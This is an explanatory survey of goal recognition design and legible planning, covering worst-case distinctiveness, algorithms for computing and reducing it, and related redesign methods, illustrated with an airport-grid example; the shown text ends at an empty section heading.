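# Goal Recognition Design and Legible Planning: Making an Agent's Goal Easy to Infer

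## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring from an agent's actions so far which of several possible goals it is pursuing. The agent and the observer can each be a person, a robot or a computer program. Most research on the problem aims to improve the methods of inference, but two lines of work aim to make the inference easier. Goal recognition design changes the agent's environment or the sensors that observe the agent, while legible planning changes how the agent behaves.

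Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, illustrate the difficulty with an airport terminal reduced to a grid. Passengers come in through a single entrance and head for one of two gates, domestic or international, moving one square at a time, straight ahead, back or sideways. Both gates lie four squares ahead of the entrance, one two squares to the left and the other two squares to the right, so the shortest walk to either takes six steps. A passenger who goes straight ahead can take four steps before she has to turn, and until she does, an observer can't tell which gate she is heading for. Another passenger going to the same gate might turn as soon as she comes in, revealing her goal with her first step, and walk the same distance.

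### Goals, plans and policies

In goal recognition, the passenger is the actor, and a security officer who watches her is the observer. The two gates are the candidate goals, a list the officer has before anyone comes in. The officer chooses only from that list, so if the passenger is looking for a pharmacy, the officer will still divide all the probability between the gates.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting point to a goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest cost of any plan for its goal. Each gate in the airport has fifteen optimal plans, because the two sideways steps can fall anywhere among the six, so an officer who knows the gate still doesn't know the route. Largely for this reason, Masters and Vered (2021) want researchers to stop using "goal recognition" and "plan recognition" interchangeably. They explain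 in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, that an observer who has identified the plan also knows the goal, but the reverse does not always hold.

A fixed sequence of actions is enough only where the outcome of every action is certain. If a crowd may push the passenger one square to the left, she needs to know what to do from wherever she ends up. A policy is a rule that tells her this by giving an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The usual setting for policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model that consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a cost or reward for acting. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state includes the position of the ball and the number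 of strokes so far, an action is a choice of club and shot, harder shots have less certain results, and every stroke costs 1. An optimal policy has the lowest expected cost, which for a golfer is the lowest expected score.

### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, liken it to planning in reverse, since a planner starts from a goal and looks for actions. The simplest method is to keep every goal for which some optimal plan fits the observed actions and eliminate the rest. Ramírez and Geffner had proposed a method of this kind a year earlier, and in the 2010 paper they give an example where it fails. An agent on an 11-by-11 grid reaches one of six possible goals by a route that is not a shortest route to any of them,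 so the method eliminates all six, including the one the agent reached.

To tolerate a wasted step the observer needs probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with that goal would have acted as this one did, and here planning comes in. Baker and colleagues, who call the whole procedure inverse planning, assume that people expect actors to choose efficient actions most of the time but not always. In a setting like the airport, where every action has a certain outcome, one can write the assumption as

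$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{state}, \text{goal}) \propto \exp(-\beta \times \text{cost of reaching the goal by way of that action}).$$

β sets how strictly the actor keeps to the most efficient route to its goal. When β is zero the actor moves at random, and when β is very large it never wastes a step. The more efficient the observed actions would have been for reaching a goal, the more probable that goal becomes.

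Suppose the officer starts at even odds and the passenger walks four squares ahead. The hall is symmetrical, so each of those steps is equally likely for either gate and the odds stay even. The passenger then steps towards the domestic gate. If that is her goal, she needs two steps in all, including this one. If her goal is the international gate, she needs four, because she must take three more to get back across. With β = 1, the ratio of the likelihoods is $e^{-2}$ to $e^{-4}$, or about 7.4 to 1 (the normalising constants cancel because the gates mirror each other). The probability of the domestic gate rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 2, it would rise to 0.98. The prior also matters. If the officer knows that four in five passengers fly internationally, the same step with β = 1 raises the probability of the domestic gate from 0.2 to only 0.65.

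Ramírez and Geffner instead compute the likelihood only from a difference in plan costs. For each goal, they run an ordinary planning program twice to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. In the airport example, both plans for the domestic gate cost 6, so the likelihood is 0.5. For the international gate, the costs are 8 and 6, so with β = 1 the likelihood is 0.12. An officer using this method would finish with a probability of 0.81 for the domestic gate, compared with 0.88 for the officer who reasoned step by step.

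The gap is small, but it comes from a real difference between the two rules. Baker and colleagues' rule compares each step with the other steps available from that square. Ramírez and Geffner's compares the whole observed route with the best alternative and, as they acknowledge, ignores how many plans fit the observations and how many don't. Only one of the fifteen shortest routes to the domestic gate fits what the officer saw, yet the formula gives that route an even chance. Anyone who designs a building or a robot so that observers can easily infer goals has to assume that the observers use some rule of this sort (an observer model), and the choice of rule can affect the result.

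The four steps ahead are uninformative to the officer only because of where the gates are. Ramírez and Geffner describe a similar grid with a third goal directly in front of the actor. There, a first step forward is evidence for the middle goal, even though it also starts a shortest route to each of the others. An actor bound for the left or right goal could just as well have started by going sideways, which would have wasted steps for an actor bound for the middle. An observer can therefore also use the actions an actor could have taken but didn't as evidence of its goal.

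### Whether people reason this way

Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with human judgment. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through simple mazes, 17 squares wide and 9 high, and were told it was an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and the shortest routes to goals A and B ran together around it. Participants rated A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall, when one more step made its goal clear, much as the turn does in the airport. When the wall had a gap, the dot moved exactly as before, but participants gave B lower early ratings, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

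The best inverse-planning model correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, but this alone is weaker support than it looks, because a crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards reached 0.96. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from a small group of clips in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally but the earlier route did not. When the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The crude rule, which uses only the latest movement, rated them almost equally likely.

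The model that scored 0.97 also allows the dot to change its goal on the way. A model with a single fixed goal scored lowest, at 0.82, because it had to treat every change of direction as noise. This is a slight problem for the rest of the field, which, as Masters and Vered observe, usually assumes implicitly that the goal doesn't change. It may matter less in ordinary cases, since Baker and colleagues included some complicated routes specifically to tell the models apart, and all the models made similar predictions on most clips.

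### Whether the actor wants its goal known

The passenger catching a flight is an example of keyhole recognition, in which the actor is unaware of the observer, or indifferent to it, and behaves as it would have anyway. In intended recognition, the actor knows about the observer and tries to make its goal clear. Kautz, in a chapter on a formal theory of plan recognition, credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981). In the adversarial case, the actor tries to hide its goal. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, extended an existing theory to such actors. To do so, they had to drop the assumption, made in most earlier work, that the observer sees every action.

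In the airport, a passenger reaches her gate in six steps whether she wants the officer to know which gate it is, wants to hide it, or is indifferent. The first passenger turns at the entrance, the second walks straight ahead for four steps, and the third may do either. Since none of them takes extra steps, the officer cannot use wasted effort to tell a deceptive passenger from an indifferent one.

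Masters and Vered also point out that the three labels describe the recognition problem as the observer sees it, and that the observer may be wrong. Keyhole recognition is the default in the literature when authors do not specify a type, and research on deceptive planning commonly assumes a naive observer who always believes that the actor is behaving naturally. Keren and colleagues also began with the keyhole case. A later section considers what happens to their results when the actor hides its goal.

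### Changing the setting or changing the behaviour

The officer's difficulty in the airport comes partly from the layout of the room. Keren and colleagues measure it by the most steps an actor can take before its goal must become clear. They call this number worst-case distinctiveness, and here it is four. They then look for changes to the room that would reduce it. A barrier directly in front of the entrance forces every passenger to step sideways first, which reveals their goal immediately and reduces the number to zero. Both walks still take six steps. This first version of the theory assumed that actors follow optimal plans, that actions have certain outcomes, and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes the first and third assumptions and treats sensors as something else a designer can change. If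 the officer cannot see the square beside the entrance, a passenger can turn there unnoticed even with the barrier in place, and a camera on that square would reveal the turn.

The other approach, which comes from robotics, changes how the actor moves and leaves the room as it is. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and with confidence. Their experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict, and they concluded that robots will have to plan their motion differently to work smoothly with people. A robot porter in the airport could move legibly without losing efficiency by turning at the entrance, but in other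 layouts the legible route is less efficient.

The idea of influencing agents by arranging their surroundings in advance is older than either paper. In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote about social laws for artificial agents, which are rules set in advance that forbid some actions. Keren and colleagues say their barriers can be seen as laws of this kind. They also see a link to mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that participants' own choices lead to a desired result. Zhang, Chen and Parkes published a general approach to environment design with a single agent in 2009. Goal recognition design uses environment design for the narrower purpose of making the passenger's goal easier to infer, while still letting her reach her own gate, if possible without a longer walk.

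In a later survey, also called *Goal Recognition Design* (2020), Keren, Gal and Karpas present redesigning the environment as a possible complement to methods in which the actor chooses behaviour that explains its intentions. They argue that redesign helps even a fully cooperative actor, because limiting how long its goal can stay unclear reduces its need to give explanations or spend extra effort making its behaviour clear to the observer.

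## Worst-case distinctiveness: how long a goal can stay hidden

Keren and colleagues proposed worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) to measure how long a goal can stay unclear, which a designer must know before trying to limit it. The measure uses their three founding assumptions of optimal plans, certain outcomes and full observation. Under these assumptions, the observer can safely infer the goal by elimination because the actor never takes the wasted steps that make this method fail in other settings.

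### The definition

A path is the beginning of a plan, anything from no actions at all to the whole plan. It is non-distinctive if there are two different goals, G′ and G″, such that the path begins some optimal plan for G′ and also begins some optimal plan for G″. Otherwise it is distinctive. The wcd of a setting is the length of its longest non-distinctive path:

$$wcd = \max \{\, |\pi| : \pi \text{ is a non-distinctive path} \,\}$$

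where |π| is the number of actions in the path π.

The airport has five non-distinctive paths: staying at the entrance, and walking one, two, three or four squares straight ahead. A sideways step towards one gate lengthens the shortest walk to the other from six steps to eight, so a path with a sideways step can begin an optimal plan for only one gate. The longest of the five paths has four steps, so the wcd is 4.

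A path is non-distinctive as long as at least two goals remain possible, even if the observer has ruled out others. *Solving Goal Recognition Design using ASP* (Son, Sabuncu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three goals on a grid, where the longest non-distinctive path runs two squares up and two to the right. The first step to the right rules out one goal. The other two remain possible until the end of the path, so the wcd is 4.

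In their 2019 paper, Keren and colleagues replaced optimal plans with legal plans, meaning whatever plans the designer assumes an actor might follow, and measured wcd by cost instead of number of steps. The two measures are the same when every action costs 1. When action costs differ, wcd values are hard to compare across domains. For optimal actors in full view, the average wcd was about 42 for a set of maintenance tasks aboard a spaceship, where actions differ in cost, and no more than about 10 in seven other test domains.

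*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) still uses the 2014 definition of wcd, the longest beginning shared by plans for two different goals. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also treats wcd as the standard measure, but computes it for a particular agent by counting the opening actions that agent would take whatever its goal. This can give a lower value. For example, a passenger who always turns at the entrance has a wcd of 0, even though the hall has a wcd of 4.

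### Why a goal that has become clear stays clear

Every prefix of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive. By definition, a non-distinctive path π is a prefix of an optimal plan for G′ and of an optimal plan for G″. Any prefix ρ of π is also a prefix of both plans, so ρ is non-distinctive.

A distinctive path stays distinctive however the actor continues, because every prefix of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive. Every optimal path therefore consists of a non-distinctive stretch, possibly empty, followed by a distinctive one. Once an actor has taken more than wcd steps, its path is longer than any non-distinctive path, so at most one goal can remain. In the airport example, the goal is always clear by the fifth step, provided the officer has watched from the entrance. The wcd is thus the largest number of observations that can leave the goal uncertain.

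Some actors reach their goal before that extra observation. Suppose a café stands against the far wall, midway between the gates and four squares straight ahead of the entrance. A passenger going to the café takes four steps, which are also the first four steps of a shortest walk to either gate. Her whole path is non-distinctive, so the officer learns her goal only because she stops.

The proof also depends on how the observer draws inferences. Keren and colleagues warn that it fails for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which compares plan costs. With the café in place, a first step ahead counts as evidence for the café, as it did for the middle goal in their grid. If there are two gates on the left and her second step is to the left, the café is ruled out and the two gates tie. Her goal seemed clear after the first step but no longer does, so a wcd of 4 does not guarantee that an officer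 who reasons this way can identify it at the fifth step.

### Searching path by path

The most direct way to find the wcd is to list every path up to the length of the longest optimal plan and look for the longest one that fits two goals. Even in the airport, a hall of five by five squares, there are 1,350 six-step paths from the entrance.

Keren and colleagues cut the list down with a breadth-first search, which examines all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on. Their version, wcd-bfs, extends a path only if it is non-distinctive, since no extension of a distinctive path can matter. To test a path, it runs a planning program for each goal that was still possible one step earlier. The goal remains possible if

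$$\text{cost so far} + \text{lowest cost from here} = \text{lowest cost from the start}.$$

From the entrance a passenger can step left, right or ahead. A step ahead passes the test for both gates, since 1 + 5 = 6. A step left passes for the left gate but fails for the right one, since 1 + 7 = 8. A step right likewise fails for the left gate, so the search drops both paths. After each further step ahead, the search also tries a step back, which fails for both gates. At the far wall no paths are left to extend, and the search ends after testing 18 paths.

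A simple bound can end some searches sooner. Two goals cannot share a path longer than the shorter of their optimal plans, so the wcd is never greater than the second-highest optimal cost among the goals. In the airport, the optimal plan for each gate has a cost of 6, so the bound is 6. The bound helps little in a large problem, because with b possible actions at every step, even a bound of 6 allows up to $b^6$ paths of that length, and the search must run the planner several times for each path it tests.

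### Two passengers and a discount

Keren and colleagues' other method, latest-split, is a compilation, meaning it rewrites one kind of problem as another that existing software can solve. It turns the search for the wcd into a single planning problem about two imaginary passengers. They enter the hall together, one bound for each gate, and the planner must get both to their gates at the lowest total cost.

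At first the passengers can only move together. A joint move costs 2 − ε, slightly less than the total of 2 for moving separately. At any point the planner can use a zero-cost action called "split", after which the passengers move separately, at a cost of 1 per move, and can never move jointly again. The first passenger then walks all the way to her gate before the second one moves. This order doesn't change the total cost, and it means the planner doesn't have to consider every way of interleaving their steps.

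If both passengers take shortest routes, the total cost is 12 minus ε for each step they take together, so the lowest-cost solution keeps them together longest. With ε = 0.1, the total is 12 if they split at the entrance, 11.8 if they split after two steps, and 11.6 if they split after four. A fifth joint step would take one of them away from her gate and raise the total to 13.5. The planner therefore splits them after four steps, and the wcd is 4.

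The discount has to be small enough that neither passenger takes a detour to collect more of it. When costs are whole numbers, a detour adds at least 1 to the total. On optimal plans the passengers share at most wcd steps, so their discounts add up to at most ε × wcd. Keren and colleagues require this sum to be less than the cost of the smallest detour:

$$\varepsilon \times wcd < 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{1}{wcd}.$$

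Nobody knows the wcd before solving the problem, but it cannot exceed the second-highest optimal cost, $C^*_{second}$. Any discount that satisfies

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{C^*_{second}}$$

therefore satisfies the first condition as well. In the airport the second-highest cost is 6, so the discount must be below 1/6, which is safely below the 1/4 that the true wcd of 4 would permit.

This limit is stricter than the airport needs. One passenger has to walk two extra steps to gain a fifth joint step, and no discount below 2 would offset them. In practice, designers can leave a wide margin. In slides for a 2019 tutorial, Keren and colleagues compile the same hall with a cost of 10,000 for a separate move and 19,980 for a joint one, a discount of 0.002 of a step. The best solution then costs 119,920 instead of 120,000. Their 2019 paper extends the limit to actions of unequal cost by making ε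 a fraction of each action's cost. This fraction must be smaller than the ratio of the least difference in cost between any two paths to the highest cost of a legal plan for the goal in question.

### More than two goals

Latest-split handles two goals at a time, which is enough to find the wcd when outcomes are deterministic and every action is observed. A path that fits five goals also fits any two of them, so the calculation for at least one pair will find the longest non-distinctive path in the whole problem. No pair can produce a longer one, because a path that fits two goals is non-distinctive by definition. The wcd is therefore the highest value for any pair.

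With ten goals, comparing every pair means solving 45 separate planning problems. The alternative is a single problem with ten imaginary agents, one for each goal, but the planner then needs a version of every action for each group of agents that might move together, which makes 1,023 versions of each action. The pairwise method fails when actions have random outcomes, because chance can then determine which goals remain possible. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh) gives an example with three goals in which comparing pairs yields 1.5 but the correct answer is 2.

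### Running times

Keren and colleagues tested both methods on 710 problems from four domains. Grid navigation resembles the airport example, and IPC-Grid+ adds locks and keys. In logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and in block-words the actor stacks blocks to spell a word. Each run had a 30-minute limit. The table shows each method's average time, average number of search nodes expanded, and share of problems solved.

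| Domain | Problems | Time, wcd-bfs | Time, latest-split | Nodes, wcd-bfs | Nodes, latest-split | Solved, wcd-bfs / latest-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 94 | 20.3 | 0.4 | 928 | 48 | 100% / 100% |
| IPC-Grid+ | 163 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1,263 | 2,329 | 100% / 100% |
| Logistics | 220 | 59.6 | 27.5 | 51,948 | 86,596 | 89% / 92% |
| Block-words | 233 | 45.6 | 1.9 | 3,816 | 3,473 | 99% / 100% |

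The 2014 paper gives no unit for the times, but they are almost certainly seconds. An average of 59.6 minutes is impossible under a 30-minute limit, and no planner of the period could expand 86,596 nodes in 27.5 milliseconds. The 2019 paper gives latest-split times in seconds, with averages between 0.3 and 4.2 across eight domains. The later tests used different problems, including smaller ones for logistics, so these results do not show that the method became faster.

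Latest-split was faster in every domain. Keren and colleagues describe the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude. On average, it was about 50 times as fast in grid navigation, 24 times in block-words, 5 times in IPC-Grid+ and twice as fast in logistics. It was faster even in the two domains where it expanded more nodes, because each node in wcd-bfs requires separate runs of a planner, while a node in latest-split is one step in a single run. Both methods slowed as the wcd increased, wcd-bfs much more sharply.

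Son and colleagues later wrote the definition of worst-case distinctiveness as a logical statement that some shared beginning exists and every other shared beginning is at most as long. They gave this statement to a solver for answer-set programming, which finds solutions that satisfy a set of logical rules. When Keren and colleagues compared this approach with latest-split on problems with full observation, it took up to 30% less time.

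### Likelihood and the worst case

Of the fifteen shortest walks to each gate, only one goes straight ahead for four steps, and five turn at the entrance. If a passenger chose among them at random, her goal would stay unclear for an average of 1.3 steps, a third of the wcd.

That average assumes she has no preference among equally short walks. A passenger who wants to hide her gate without walking further than necessary will always choose the straight walk, so the officer will always face the worst case. Keren and colleagues note that people who want to protect their privacy can use the same calculation to find such a route. Here the worst case is more useful than the average, and computing it requires no data on how passengers choose among equally short walks.

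Leaving out what the observer already knows about the goals is harder to defend. Wayllace and colleagues criticise wcd for implicitly assuming that the observer has no such information, when a user's profile, for example, might make some goals much more likely than others. If 99 passengers in 100 fly domestically, the officer is 99% sure of the gate before anyone moves, but the wcd is still 4. The longest non-distinctive path may even lead only to goals that hardly anyone pursues. Wayllace and colleagues therefore propose expected-case distinctiveness (ecd), which weights the goals by their prior probabilities.

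An observer can also become nearly sure of the goal from the actions themselves while the path is still non-distinctive. In the hall with the café, suppose the officer starts with equal odds on the three destinations and passengers choose at random between equally short next steps. Someone bound for the café always steps ahead, while someone bound for a gate does so half the time. After three steps ahead the probability of the café is 0.8, and after four it is 0.89, but the definition of wcd still treats all four steps as non-distinctive.

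Wayllace and colleagues also point out that some changes make goals easier to infer without affecting the wcd. This happens when a designer can shorten several non-distinctive paths but not the longest one.

These objections matter less to an officer who cannot act until only one goal is possible. If the officer can open a gate or send help at 90% confidence, wcd may greatly overstate how long the officer must wait.

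### What a wcd of 0 guarantees

The empty path begins every plan, so it is always non-distinctive and wcd is never below 0. When wcd equals 0, the first action of any optimal actor identifies its goal, but the observer still has to see that action. Because wcd does not include the cost of the action that reveals the goal, it can be 0 even when the first action accounts for most of the plan's cost.

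*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* lists a stricter measure for observers who also want to know the route. This measure, worst-case plan distinctiveness, is the longest beginning that two plans share. With the barrier in front of the airport entrance, the wcd is 0, but two shortest walks to the same gate can still share their first four steps and differ only in whether the passenger turns again on the fifth step or the sixth. An officer who wants to know which squares the passenger will cross may therefore have to wait as long as before.

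The guarantee also holds only for goals on the officer's list. If a passenger turns left to look for a pharmacy, which isn't on the list, the officer will be certain after one step that she is heading for the left gate.

Finally, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the actor and the sensors. Keren and colleagues calculate that, even with the barrier, the wcd is 1 if the officer cannot see one of the squares beside the entrance, and 6 if passengers may take two more steps than necessary. In the second case, a passenger can turn left at the barrier, walk to the far wall and step back to the middle, and after six steps either gate could still be the goal.

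## Changing the environment so that goals show earlier

A designer who can compute the wcd of a setting can also look for changes that lower it. In the first version of the problem, the only possible change is to remove actions, as a barrier removes the move from one square to the next. Keren and colleagues look for the set of removed actions, R, that solves

$$\min_{R}\ \bigl(wcd_R,\ |R|\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^*_R(G) = C^*(G)\ \text{ for every goal } G.$$

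Here $wcd_R$ is the wcd after the removals, |R| is the number of removed actions, and $C^*(G)$ and $C^*_R(G)$ are the lowest costs of reaching goal G before and after. The number of removals only breaks ties, so ten barriers that bring the wcd to 0 are better than one barrier that brings it to 1. The constraint protects the actor by keeping the lowest cost of reaching each goal the same.

In the airport, only the walk straight up the middle is ambiguous, so the designer has to block it somewhere. Blocking the fourth step leaves three ambiguous steps, blocking the third leaves two, blocking the second leaves one, and blocking the first leaves none. Passengers can still reach either gate in six steps in all four cases, so the best place for the barrier is at the entrance.

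The constraint matters more in the hall with the café. The only four-step walk to the café goes straight ahead, and a barrier anywhere on it would make the trip two steps longer. The designer can instead put four screens along each side of the central aisle, starting one square in from the entrance. Anyone taking a shortest walk to a gate then has to turn at the entrance, so anyone who steps ahead must be going to the café. The wcd falls to 0 again, but the designer has to block eight moves instead of one.

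The constraint does not stop barriers from limiting the passenger's choice of route. The single barrier in the original hall leaves only five of the fifteen shortest walks to each gate. If passengers may take up to two extra steps, one barrier is not enough to bring the wcd to 0, and Keren and colleagues use three in their 2019 paper.

### Searching only the worst pair of plans

The simplest search, exhaustive-reduce, tries removing each action on its own, then each pair, then each set of three, and computes the wcd each time. The airport hall has 80 possible moves between neighbouring squares, so there are 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three.

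Pruned-reduce shortens the search by using the two plans that the wcd calculation produces. These are complete plans for different goals that share the longest non-distinctive path. In the hall, one plan goes four squares ahead and two left, and the other goes four squares ahead and two right. Together they contain eight different moves, so the search starts with eight removals to try instead of 80.

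For each removal, the search checks whether every goal keeps its lowest cost. If any goal's lowest cost rises, the search drops that branch, because removing more actions can never lower it again. Otherwise it computes the new wcd, records the result if it is the best so far, and finds the new worst pair of plans. It then tries removing one more action from that pair, keeping a list of the sets it has tried to avoid repeats. In the hall, removing the first step ahead gives a wcd of 0, and the other seven removals give values between 1 and 3.

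The search can ignore all other actions because any set of removals that lowers the wcd must include an action from at least one of the two worst plans. If a designer removes only actions that appear in neither plan, both plans still work, and both are still optimal because removing actions cannot create a better plan. Their shared beginning therefore still fits two goals, so the wcd cannot fall.

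That action may come after the plans have separated. In the hall with the café, the designer cannot change the shared walk up the middle and has to block the turns that lead off it. One screen alone does not lower the wcd. If it blocks the left turn at the far wall, passengers for the café and the right gate can still share four steps, so the wcd stays at 4 until a second screen blocks the right turn as well. The search therefore has to continue even when a change brings no improvement.

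Pruning also relies on the cost constraint. If a change could raise a goal's lowest cost, longer plans would become optimal, and these might share a longer beginning. In an example from Keren and colleagues, a rule makes all passengers visit the square to the right of the entrance. The shortest walk to the left gate then takes eight steps, and the wcd rises from 4 to 5. Their 2019 paper proves that pruning is safe if changes do not interfere with each other, their order does not affect whether the constraints allow them, and no change can add a non-distinctive path. It also corrects an error in the 2014 pseudocode, which initially sets the best wcd found so far to 0, a value that no result could beat.

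### How often a change helps

In 2014, Keren and colleagues tested both searches on the four domains they had used to time the wcd calculation, with the same 30-minute limit.

| Result | Grid navigation | IPC-Grid+ | Logistics | Block-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches completed, exhaustive-reduce | 9% | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Searches completed, pruned-reduce | 95% | 85% | 86% | 63% |
| Problems improved, exhaustive-reduce | 18% | 28% | 5% | 2% |
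| Problems improved, pruned-reduce | 21% | 47% | 14% | 9% |
| Average fall in wcd where improved, exhaustive-reduce | 1.64 | 2.07 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Average fall in wcd where improved, pruned-reduce | 3.45 | 3.36 | 3.46 | 1 |

Pruning clearly helps, but even the better search improved fewer than half of the problems in every domain. Lack of time explains only some of the failures. In grid navigation, pruned-reduce completed 95% of its searches and improved 21% of the problems, so it ruled out every permitted set of removals in at least 74%. The same calculation gives at least 72% in logistics, 54% in block-words and 38% in IPC-Grid+. In those problems, no permitted set of removals can make the goal clear sooner without lengthening the shortest plan for some goal. The airport is easier to improve because each gate has many shortest routes, so a barrier can block the ambiguous one without making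 the trip longer. No barrier would help if both gates were at the end of a single corridor.

In 2019, Keren and colleagues reported improvements in a higher share of problems. Removing up to four actions lowered the wcd in 67% of grid-navigation problems, 53% in logistics, 50% in IPC-Grid+ and 40% in block-words. These problems were easier, since each had only two goals and some were smaller. The gains were modest. In grid navigation, where the average wcd was about 10, removals lowered it by an average of 1.3. In the spaceship maintenance domain, which had by far the highest wcd, no permitted change lowered the wcd in any problem.

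Newer software searches much faster but doesn't succeed much more often. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* uses a planner to list the optimal plans for every goal at the start, up to a limit of 1,000, then compares the listed plans to find the wcd of each new layout. On problems that both methods could improve, it took between 1 and 8 seconds on average, while the 2014 method took between 64 and 345. It still improved the wcd in only about 16% of 300 new problems. These failures are less informative, because in some grids the planner spent the whole 15 minutes listing plans.

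Where redesign fails, the observer must work with the remaining ambiguity. *WoRD* (2026), a method for inferring where a moving agent is heading, explains that routes to different goals may look alike for a long time because the wcd is large. The method computes a probability for each destination and assumes that the observer does not influence the agent or its surroundings.

### Ordering constraints and plan libraries

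Designers often don't need to forbid an action altogether and can instead require the actor to meet a condition first, which Keren and colleagues call action conditioning. Suppose passengers for the left gate have to collect a key from the corner to the left of the entrance. This doesn't lengthen their walk, but it makes them start by going left. Anyone who goes right or straight ahead must be heading for the right gate, so the wcd is 0 without a barrier.

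In some settings, only an ordering constraint will work. Keren and colleagues describe a robot that rearranges blocks to reach one of two arrangements. Forbidding it to move any one of the blocks would make at least one arrangement unachievable. But if the gripper starts closed and can only open wider, the robot has to lift narrow blocks before wide ones. With this constraint and a sensor on one of the blocks, the robot's first action reveals its goal. In their tests with full observation, ordering constraints helped in 23% of problems in a warehouse domain, compared with 11% for removing actions. Allowing both raised the share of problems helped from 67% to 82% in grid navigation and from 40% to 61% in block-words.

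*Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) uses plan libraries, which describe behaviour through rules that break each goal into smaller actions. In its football example, a player defends by running and then blocking. To attack, she either runs and kicks, in any order, or blocks and then kicks. If she starts by running, a teammate cannot tell whether she is attacking or defending, so the wcd is 1. If the designer removes the rule that lets her attack by running and kicking, her first action reveals her goal. Mirsky and colleagues require only that every goal stay achievable, which protects the actor less than keeping the lowest cost of reaching each goal unchanged.

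Removing one rule lowered the wcd of a robot football library from 2 to 1, the best possible result. It also lowered the wcd by 82% in one set of simulated libraries and by 49% in another. In Monroe, a 49-rule library of emergency-response plans, removing up to four rules did not lower the wcd, and there were far too many larger combinations to try.

Mirsky and colleagues also define plan recognition design, in which the designer minimises worst-case plan distinctiveness instead of the wcd. The plan measure is never smaller than the wcd. The two were equal in the football library, but in Monroe the wcd was 6 and the plan measure was 10, because the same goal can be pursued in many ways. Where removing rules helped, it lowered both measures by nearly the same percentage, so a designer could often solve the easier problem of minimising the wcd and still get most of the benefit for plan recognition.

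The airport is an exception. According to *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, making the whole route clear from the first step requires removing three moves instead of one. The designer can block the forward step from the entrance and from the square on either side of it. This leaves only one shortest route to each gate, along the side wall.

### Changing what the actor knows or wants

A designer can also leave the hall as it is and change what passengers know about it. In *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents* (Keren, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the actor has incomplete information about its environment, while the observer has complete information and can reveal some of it before the actor starts. The designer chooses which facts to reveal.

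Revealing more can make goals show later. Suppose passengers wrongly believe that building work has closed the middle of the hall. They all turn at the entrance, so the officer learns their gates immediately. If the officer told them that the middle was open, they might walk straight ahead, and the wcd would rise from 0 to 4. The officer benefits from the passengers' mistake, and the cost constraint allows this as long as their walks are no longer.

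*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) takes a related approach using rewards. It models the agent's decisions as an MDP and looks for incentives that lead different types of agent to behave differently. In the airport, the designer might offer a small voucher in the corner to the left of the entrance. A passenger going to the left gate could collect it without walking any farther, while one going to the right gate would have to walk four extra steps. The voucher leaves every route open, but it works only if left-gate passengers want it enough to choose the route past it and right-gate passengers don't want it enough to make the detour.

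### Acting while the actor moves

All of these changes happen before the actor starts. In 2021, Gall, Ruml and Keren studied an active form of goal recognition design. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) summarises it as allowing the observer to change the environment to make the actor reveal its goal earlier.

If the officer has a movable barrier, for example, she can wait until a passenger has walked two squares ahead and then close the next one. The passenger has to turn and can still reach her gate in six steps. Passengers who turn at the entrance never meet the barrier. But the officer learns the goal two steps later than with a fixed barrier, and if the passenger was going to the café, the barrier adds two steps to her walk.

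In their 2020 survey, Keren and colleagues describe other ways to intervene. Bisson and colleagues (2011) let an observer change a feature of the environment to provoke an opponent into showing its intentions. Mirsky and colleagues (2018) have the observer ask the actor questions, chosen by how much the answers are likely to narrow down the goals. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Shvo and McIlraith (2020) let the observer sense and act in the world. The observer uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. It picks the landmark that best separates the remaining goals, plans how to check it, and eliminates the goals that do not fit the result.

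These methods can respond to what a particular actor has done so far, but they need an observer present and able to act in time. As of 2020, Keren and colleagues had found no work that combined them with changes made in advance. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* develops the information-gathering side further. Its observer estimates the probability of each of the actor's possible goals and chooses actions to reduce its uncertainty.

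### Redesign for other purposes

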